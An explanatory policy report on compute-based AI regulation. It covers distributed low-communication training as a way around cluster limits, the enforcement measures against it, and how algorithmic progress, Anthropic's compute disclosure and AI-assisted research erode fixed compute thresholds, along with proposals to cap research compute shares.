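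The groups also have to wait for the slowest among them, so one broken chip can stop the rest. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a cluster of 2.4 million chips. Each chip fails once a year on average, so one fails somewhere in the cluster every 13 seconds. Even with software that drops the faulty section and keeps training, the simulated cluster did useful work only 40 per cent of the time.

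### Joining large sites by cable

A developer with enough money can keep the ordinary training method and buy faster links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, outlines a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and together the sites would use 10 gigawatts.

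The sites would process a batch in about five seconds and then have a quarter of a second to exchange gradients. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle than distance, since light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre, but each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and cause a delay of no more than five days in a 100-day run.

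Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure, a network across several states needs many permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the cables can carry. But some developers already train across sites. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model, and quotes an analyst who says Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites with fibre.

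If a high limit counts each building separately, a company could obey it at all 23 of Epoch AI's sites and still carry out the largest training run in history. A low limit avoids this problem, because even the smallest site would draw as much power as Colossus did in early 2025, which is too much to overlook. A regulator only needs to define linked sites as one cluster, as the Commerce Department's proposed rule and the MIRI treaty both do.

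### Low-communication training

The other approach is to exchange less data. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the sites average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

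Here M is the number of sites, θ is the set of parameters they all started from, and θ₁ to θ_M are the sets they ended with. The sites use Δ to update the shared model, and each starts the next round from the result. Exchanging data once every H steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of H. The inventors found only a small loss of quality with H as high as 500.

The copies of the model diverge between exchanges because each learns from different text, and averaging them produces a slightly worse model than training a single copy. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern held up to 10,000 sites, which nobody has tested, matching a centralised run would take six times as much compute.

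Later versions compress the updates and send them in pieces while the chips continue to work. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets each site train at its own pace without waiting for the others, and a central program merges the updates from the sites that have sent them. In the simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 independent groups raised the share of useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. A company with all its chips on one campus would also want that gain in reliability. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the models did about as well as those trained in the ordinary way.

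### What open projects have trained

Several groups have used such methods to train models in public, over the internet. The last column of the table applies the model formula, 6 × P × D.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
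| Orion-100B (June 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

The early results were weak. On MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, and Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, which is no better than guessing. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, along with 67.1 per cent for its own model. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way in 2023 on nearly twice as much text as the Covenant model, scored 65.6 per cent. Llama did better than the Covenant model on some other tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending to a short description (84.3 per cent against 80.6).

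Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models were trained on different data. Their project also benefited from almost three years of improvements in training methods. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the model as one people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. The project is still strong evidence that slow links need not ruin a model of this size. About 20 participants supplied the chips, which spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing rather than waiting for data.

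Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it was a test of speed, and its developers stopped training after about two days, having used roughly a seven-hundredth of the compute. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the model trained about 65 per cent as fast as it would have on the same chips in one data centre. That figure appears to exclude the pauses for merging updates, which took 18 per cent of the time, so the overall speed was probably a little over half that of a single data centre. The chips were in five professional data centres with good connections, not in people's homes.

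Covenant-72B is the largest completed run of this kind, and Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in such projects had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, the projects would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that they would hold, because the projects would have to obtain enough chips. A 100-day run at the peak speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is around the training compute of GPT-4 and 20 times the treaty's cap.

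### The objection from divided clusters

If many small clusters can train one model together, limiting the size of each cluster doesn't limit the size of the training run. Developers can make the run larger by adding clusters, though splitting it loses some efficiency. A limit meant to prevent large training runs would then only make them more expensive.

The MIRI treaty's definition of a cluster already covers this case, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the wording isn't enough, because each site would look permissible on its own and inspectors would have to prove that the sites were connected. In a later MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed low limits by dividing the hardware among sites, at a cost that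 rises steeply with scale. The exact costs are uncertain because he extrapolates far beyond published experiments, but he considers the general finding robust.

The objection matters much less for reporting laws. Dividing the hardware doesn't change the total training compute or the duties that depend on it. It could only help the developer hide the run, and a company that wants to sell the model has little reason to pay for a slower, more expensive run to avoid reporting, though it might accept that expense to evade a ban.

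Public projects pose a different difficulty. Covenant-72B let anyone join or leave during training without approval. A government could easily find out about such a run but would have no single owner to fine or building to close. Epoch AI concludes that these projects limit the scale of models that regulation can affect, as long as enforcement relies on large data centres.

### Counting memory as well as speed

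The treaty originally defined a regulated cluster only by its computing power. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s.

In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, along with the gradients and other records that training needs, so a site's memory determines the largest model it can train. A developer with plenty of chips but little memory at each site can train a small model on more and more text, with diminishing returns, or split the model between sites, which then have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so a limit on speed alone would let a small site hold a much larger model.

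Rahman estimates that the change would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about 50 per cent and require about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. In an earlier summary of the research, MIRI said the cost would nearly double, but for models at the frontier. Neither increase alone would stop a rich developer. The extra sites probably matter more, because each one is another chance for the training to be discovered.

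Rahman calls the burden on everyone else minimal and says that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more of memory would have to register. But his own proposal sets the limit at 1,280 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them exceed that limit, although they are no faster than ten H100s. A university with two standard eight-chip H200 servers would have been exempt from the old rule but would be covered by the new one. The same will be true of more users as manufacturers add memory to each chip.

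The criterion also works only if splitting a model between sites remains inefficient. Orion-100B was an attempt to overcome that inefficiency, and each participant held only a fraction of the model. It processed far too little text to show whether a finished model would perform well. If a later run succeeds, the memory limit will become much less effective. Barnett suggests that governments could then lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, but they would have to search for smaller sites and intrude on more people.

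### Chip records, money and informants

Rahman also rates other measures, by how well they would work against private groups and against states and by the burden on people who aren't breaking the rules:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
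| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

He recommends the first four. These ratings are his own judgements. The simulation calculates what a divided run would cost but does not estimate how likely the authorities would be to find it.

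A chip register works better against a training run split across clusters than against a centralised one, because splitting the run wastes compute and so requires more chips in total. Location checks would also help, but many chips already in use lack the firmware for them and will remain uncheckable for as long as they are in service. New training methods prolong this problem because they can combine chips of different ages and speeds in one run. Built-in limits on fast links between chips would help less against split runs, because low-communication training is designed to work without such links.

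Auditors can use financial records to find chip purchases that are missing from a register. Banks already look for customers who split a payment into smaller sums to avoid a reporting rule, and Rahman proposes similar audits of organisations suspected of buying chips in secret. A frontier project would cost billions of dollars, which a private company could hardly hide from its bank and suppliers, though governments can pay from secret budgets. A training run only slightly above a low cap might cost no more than many firms spend on ordinary servers, so auditors would have to look through the accounts of many honest buyers.

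Rewards for whistleblowers are the cheapest of these measures, need no new technology, and work better when a training run needs more sites and staff. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and has recovered billions of dollars. The Senate's bill on illegal chip exports takes the same approach, and he would extend it to unauthorised training. But an American reward is of little use to a technician in another country's secret programme, and someone who maintains a few servers may not know what they are for.

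MIRI concluded in an April post that these measures together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Rahman, whose paper came out a month later, is more cautious. He thinks the combination would restore governments' ability to monitor training, but that no single measure would stop a determined state.

### Restricting the research

Governments could also try to stop the methods from improving. The research ban in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would cover work on better ways to train AI outside monitored sites.

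Such a ban would also harm companies that aren't trying to evade the rules. The same research helps developers keep a huge cluster running when chips fail, and lets them build where power is available instead of waiting years for one enormous grid connection. Officials would have to separate work on reliability from work on spreading training across sites, which would be difficult because Decoupled DiLoCo serves both purposes. They could perhaps allow the research inside monitored companies and forbid publication, but then they would have to prevent leaks.

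Verification is also difficult. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres would probably not open its classified research either. But few people can advance the frontier, so it is harder to recruit them unnoticed. This helps less with distributed training, where start-ups and volunteers have done much of the work.

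A ban would come too late for the existing methods. Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralised training, and Lidin and colleagues released their model, Covenant-72B, for anyone to download. Governments that set a cluster limit now would have to assume that anyone trying to get around it already knows how to train a model the way Lidin and colleagues did.

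## How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Splitting a training run across many sites lets a developer gather more compute than a cluster limit is meant to allow. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. A fixed limit therefore permits stronger models every year, even if everybody obeys it.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If training a model took 10^25 FLOP last year and training an equally capable one takes 10^24 FLOP now, efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers multiply the compute a developer uses by this gain to get effective compute. The 10^24 FLOP run has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP in last year's terms, but a legal threshold counts only the 10^24 FLOP.

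Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, prefers the term "software progress" because he thinks much of the saving in training compute comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold saving each year would compound to about a millionfold, and their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that.

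### Where the estimates come from

Researchers measure the rate of algorithmic progress in two ways. They can choose a level of capability and track how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it falls. Or they can fit an equation to a set of models, with compute and release date as inputs and capability as the output, and calculate how much less compute a model released a year later needs to reach the same capability. Both methods depend on figures for training compute, which developers mostly keep secret, and on benchmarks that stay useful for years, which are rare.

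Barnett cites the threefold figure, and Scher and colleagues assume it in their treaty. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), a statistical study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got the same central figure in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, puts many benchmarks on one scale and gives a factor of 6, 10 or 20, depending on the method.

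The sixtyfold figure comes from Scher, the treaty's lead author. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), he tracked the least compute that models released between 2023 and 2025 needed to reach each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The yearly reduction ranged from twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each score was 57, which he rounds to 60.

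| Estimate | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| The same, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, median of all scores | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
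| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, overall judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

So even Scher doesn't expect 60-fold. The 2024 figure of threefold is probably too low for current models, because it leaves out all gains made after pre-training. Ho lists a separate estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives governments an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, but that estimate also comes from a 2024 study.

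Much of the spread in the estimates comes from a lack of data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held, the compute needed for the same performance would fall fivefold every month, or about 240 million-fold a year. The statistical studies avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 study treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date, and he now agrees with a critic that this could have made the estimated rate too high or too low by a large factor.

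Scher's post drew similar criticism. One commenter blamed the steep result on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency. When Scher excluded both, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median didn't change. The commenter conceded this but still thought a method with such scattered results was unreliable, and added that developers train newer models harder for benchmarks. The same commenter's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold saving, so the two did not disagree by much. Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year.

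Scher's figures measure catch-up, or how fast other developers can reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to learn from, may be slower. Under a treaty that lets people keep existing models, developers could use those models to train new ones with less compute, so the catch-up rate would apply up to today's level of capability. Supporters of a cap mainly fear systems well above that level, where the frontier rate would apply, and that rate is harder to measure.

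### How long a line lasts

Suppose regulators set a cap at some fraction of the compute that a dangerous model would need with current methods. If M is that safety margin and r is the yearly saving, the cap keeps its purpose for:

T = log(M) ÷ log(r) years

| Yearly saving | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 | Margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
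| 20-fold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Making a cap ten times stricter adds the same amount of time whatever the starting point: about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and less than seven months if they improve 60-fold. The rate of improvement therefore matters more than how strict the cap is at the start. At the 20-fold rate that Scher now expects for catching up, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip in eleven months, rather than three years, to keep giving the same protection.

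Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a threefold yearly saving from algorithms, this would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year. At Clark's prices, training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes $69 million of chip time. Two years later, training an equally capable model would cost about $4.5 million.

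### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train its Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less. The fullest account, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), is in Chinese. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training.

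McCandlish infers that compute is a worse guide to the pace of AI than people think, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. He still considers compute essential, but wants rules to be based on what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as on the size of a single training run.

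He also says that 10^26 FLOP is too high to be the only legal threshold. According to IT之家, he said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. He believes this lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, though he can't see the competitors' figures.

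This is a good defence of the 10^25 threshold, and it was missing from Anthropic's reported replies to David Sacks in October. Sacks's side relied on a claim that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, which was more than ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. If McCandlish is right, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cover most of the models that one of the leading developers released in 2026. A 10^25 threshold would still need an exemption for small companies to protect start-ups.

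The statement covers most Claude models, but not all. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov argues that the largest, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute and now guesses 25,000. Part of his error may come from number formats, because McCandlish didn't specify whether the operations were 8-bit or 16-bit.

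Whether the news is very bad for treaties that rely on verifying compute, as the user backslashN said, depends on the treaty. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could secretly repeat such a run on it. But 10^26 is a hundred times the treaty's cap of 10^24. By the table above, a developer could reach the same capability under the cap after 4.2 years of threefold annual progress, two years at tenfold or 1.1 years at 60-fold. In Nesov's milder example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 save a factor of three, an equal model still takes 10^26.

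### More capability from the same training run

A developer can also improve a model without making its main training run bigger. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. California's law includes that stage in a model's total compute, but a rule that counts only pre-training would not distinguish between the two models.

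Using more compute at inference can make a model more capable without further training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 100 times as much. A user can also ask for many answers and keep one that passes a test. Neither method changes the model's training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that the shift toward inference undermines laws that assume progress comes from larger pre-training runs.

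Capability is also harder to measure, because a model's score now depends on how much inference it is allowed. The AI researcher Noam Brown, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #172*, wants developers to show how benchmark results change with the number of tokens, the money or the time spent. Scher tested reasoning models at their highest effort, which makes recent models look more efficient in training than they would on a fixed inference budget. He defends this by arguing that inference is cheap for anyone planning serious harm, and cites a paper in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that the price still matters for most useful work.

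A hardware limit still restricts the heaviest inference, which Barnett notes may need a cluster large enough that inspectors are already watching it. A model that needs only $24 of inference does not require a cluster that large.

Distillation also weakens the link between capability and compute, because a small model's total leaves out the training of the large model it learned from. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Such savings are one reason for the American complaints about Chinese developers. A developer under a cap could use distillation to come close to the best model already in circulation, but would need another method to go further.

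### Whether a limit would slow the research

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a hardware limit might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Barnett tested this idea in his 2025 study of 36 advances in pre-training. He collected them from the technical reports on five models: Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models each was built from. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers described the training in detail. He counted techniques that developers used rather than those other researchers cite most.

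For each advance, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute for every model trained in its experiments, and added up the results. He recorded the combined speed of the hardware separately. Some figures came from the researchers themselves, and some papers didn't give enough detail for an estimate.

| Advance | Total compute (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
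| Byte-pair encoding, a way to divide text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| The transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of the transformer's arithmetic (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips (2020) | Negligible | 51 |

A quarter of the advances took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors could check that the results matched without training a whole model.

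Barnett estimates that a limit of 8 H100s would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it in China either. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s is looser than the one he tested, and the treaty would also let researchers rent larger clusters under supervision.

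Research is getting more expensive, however. Among advances that used more than negligible compute, the total operations used to develop a new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold, both faster than computing got cheaper. If those trends continue to 2028, the median advance will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The projected 10^24 FLOP happens to equal the treaty's cap on a single training run, but it covers all the experiments in a paper, so researchers could comply by keeping each run small.

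The study has several limitations, and Barnett is open about them. They don't all point the same way:

- Papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of proving a technique at full scale, so the true compute was higher.
- Researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner, so a cap would block fewer advances than the count suggests. They might also look for techniques that suit small models.
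- Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their techniques secret, and these may need more compute.
- The study covers only pre-training, while much recent progress comes from later stages.
- Developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek invented 5 of the 17 techniques in its part of the list.

A more basic problem is that the study counts every advance equally. Half the advances may have produced nearly all the progress, or very little of it. The transformer suggests that a cap might not have stopped the important ones. It was probably the most valuable advance on the list, and its inventors trained each model on one machine that was less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

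### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares modern transformers with LSTMs, the networks that language researchers used before them. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. At 10^15 FLOP they needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP they needed 26 times less. Extrapolating the curves to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

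Most of this gain came from the transformer and from the discovery that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the other techniques it tested improved efficiency by less than tenfold in total. Frontier training compute grew about fourfold a year over the same period. So part of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may have come from a few old ones that improved efficiency more as training runs grew.

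If training runs stopped growing, the efficiency gains that depend on larger runs would stop too, and a cap would last longer than historical rates imply. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. It finds that frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

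There are good reasons not to rely on the result for 10^23 FLOP. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result extends their curves across five orders of magnitude. It also doesn't test gains from better data or later training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technical progress matters most below the frontier, where developers under a cap would be working. Its estimates of efficiency differ between developers by as much as 61-fold, so two companies under the same cap could have very different models.

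Researchers would also adapt to a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they expected to be able to do them. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is small because companies probably measure progress every few months, when training runs have had little time to grow. In his invented example, the difference is modest even over a full year. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the company had kept compute at 10^25 FLOP, the gain would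 have been 2.5-fold. At that lower rate, a 100-fold margin would last five years instead of just under four. Only the companies have the real figures, which Davidson asks them to publish.

### AI systems as researchers

All these rates describe a period when people did most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

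The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers then. Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost a year later. OpenAI's newer data are harder to explain this way. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Reasoning training comes after pre-training, so it can't directly lower that loss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

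If AI systems improve the methods that produce better AI systems, progress could feed on itself without new chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this loop with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For the loop to accelerate, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't slow progress, and each chip has to do more and more of the automated work. Tadepalli gives each condition a number that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide ranges, and the loop accelerates in 49 per cent of his simulations.

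The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else in the model combined. The loop never accelerates in simulations with the slowest fifth of rates, but it accelerates in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The same rate determines how long a fixed limit lasts and helps determine whether progress speeds up while the limit is in force.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments. A shortage of that compute could stop the loop, and Ho thinks it probably would. He still puts the chance of gains of five orders of magnitude in a single year at about 15 per cent. At that pace, a 100-fold margin would last less than five months. A cap on training wouldn't remove the chips this loop needs, because automated researchers run on inference. Only the cap's limits on experiments and a separate ban on the research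 would hinder the loop.

### Lowering the line and updating it

Lawmakers could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit every year. If they cut it threefold a year and methods improved threefold, the strongest permitted model would stay about the same. If methods improved tenfold a year, a 100-fold margin would last 3.8 years, compared with two under a fixed limit. If methods improved only twofold, the limit would unnecessarily become 1.5 times as strict each year.

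A training cap soon becomes hard to keep lowering, because the limit on unmonitored chips has to fall with it. If the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP were cut threefold each year, it would be about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, which 16 H100s can perform in 27 days. A cluster limit of 1,000 H100s would fall to 16 in under four years at that rate, and in under two if cut tenfold each year. Lowering a reporting threshold is much easier, since it only adds paperwork, but it covers more models when the number above existing thresholds is already growing. Anthropic's proposed cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, or one year at tenfold.

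Legislators could instead let officials adjust the threshold as evidence comes in. The EU's AI Act does this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it sets no formula for the changes. Experts also disagree about whether the threshold should go up or down. The same paper cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic, by contrast, wants American lawmakers to move the threshold down. A legislature that delegates the number has to say whether the law should stay focused on the frontier, which calls for a higher threshold, or on a fixed level of capability, which calls for a lower one. Otherwise, the official who sets the number will be making that policy choice.

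The official would also need numbers that only developers have. McCandlish's disclosure was voluntary, and it surprised people who follow this closely. Without the power to demand compute figures and test results, a regulator would be guessing where to set the threshold. Frequent changes would also burden developers, because a company may plan a training run many months before it starts.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies pace themselves by pre-training loss. They would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. A limit on loss automatically accounts for better algorithms, at least those that improve pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it misses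 reinforcement learning. Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, worries that companies held back in pre-training would push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. As with a compute cap, they could also use the waiting time to find better methods.

### Restricting the research

Governments could leave the limit where it is and slow research on algorithms. Barnett thinks they will have to restrict some of this research if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would restrict only research that increases general capabilities, and he accepts that this would delay benefits as well as risks.

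This would be very difficult. Governments can find and count chips, but half the techniques he studied needed no more than eight, so a ban would have to control what people study and publish. If Ho is right that better data produces much of the saving, the ban would also have to cover data, because a rule about algorithms alone would miss the companies that sell training material to AI developers. One of these companies had more than $1 billion in revenue in a year.

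Secrecy is a milder version of the same policy. Anthropic asked METR to withhold evidence that could help other developers move faster, and a company that keeps its methods secret slows others trying to catch up. But outsiders then can't measure the rate of progress, which a regulator needs to know to set a limit. A proposal called Plan A would instead make developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. After McCandlish's statement, commenters on LessWrong doubted that this assumption would hold for long, because each published advance reduces the cluster size needed.

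## Limiting how chips are used instead of how many there are

Because better algorithms weaken a limit on clusters or training runs, several proposals from the second half of 2026 restrict research on stronger models instead. A leading developer could own any number of chips, in clusters of any size, but could use only a set share of its computing power to develop stronger models. It would have to use the rest for serving customers or safety work, or leave it idle.

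The capped share covers training runs, experiments and the AI agents that do research inside the company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why delaying training runs isn't enough. While a run is delayed, researchers keep improving their methods, so capability may jump suddenly once the run begins. He calls these unused improvements a software overhang, and rivals could also steal them.

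A cap on the share of chips used for research still permits very large models. At the end of 2025, a 20 per cent cap would have left OpenAI about 350,000 of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4. However, a company that used its whole allowance on one run would have no compute left for experiments.

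### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, responded with options for American law in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

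Their simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would reserve at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models stronger. Alternatively, companies could use a model for AI research only once it was, say, nine months old. Eventually the group would like outside assessors to enforce a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 per cent existential risk per month, but that would take more preparation.

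Safety research can also make models more capable, so a company might pass off capabilities work as safety research. Under the August plan, auditors wouldn't have to tell the two apart. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so if it used that share to build a stronger model, its competitors would learn the method too.

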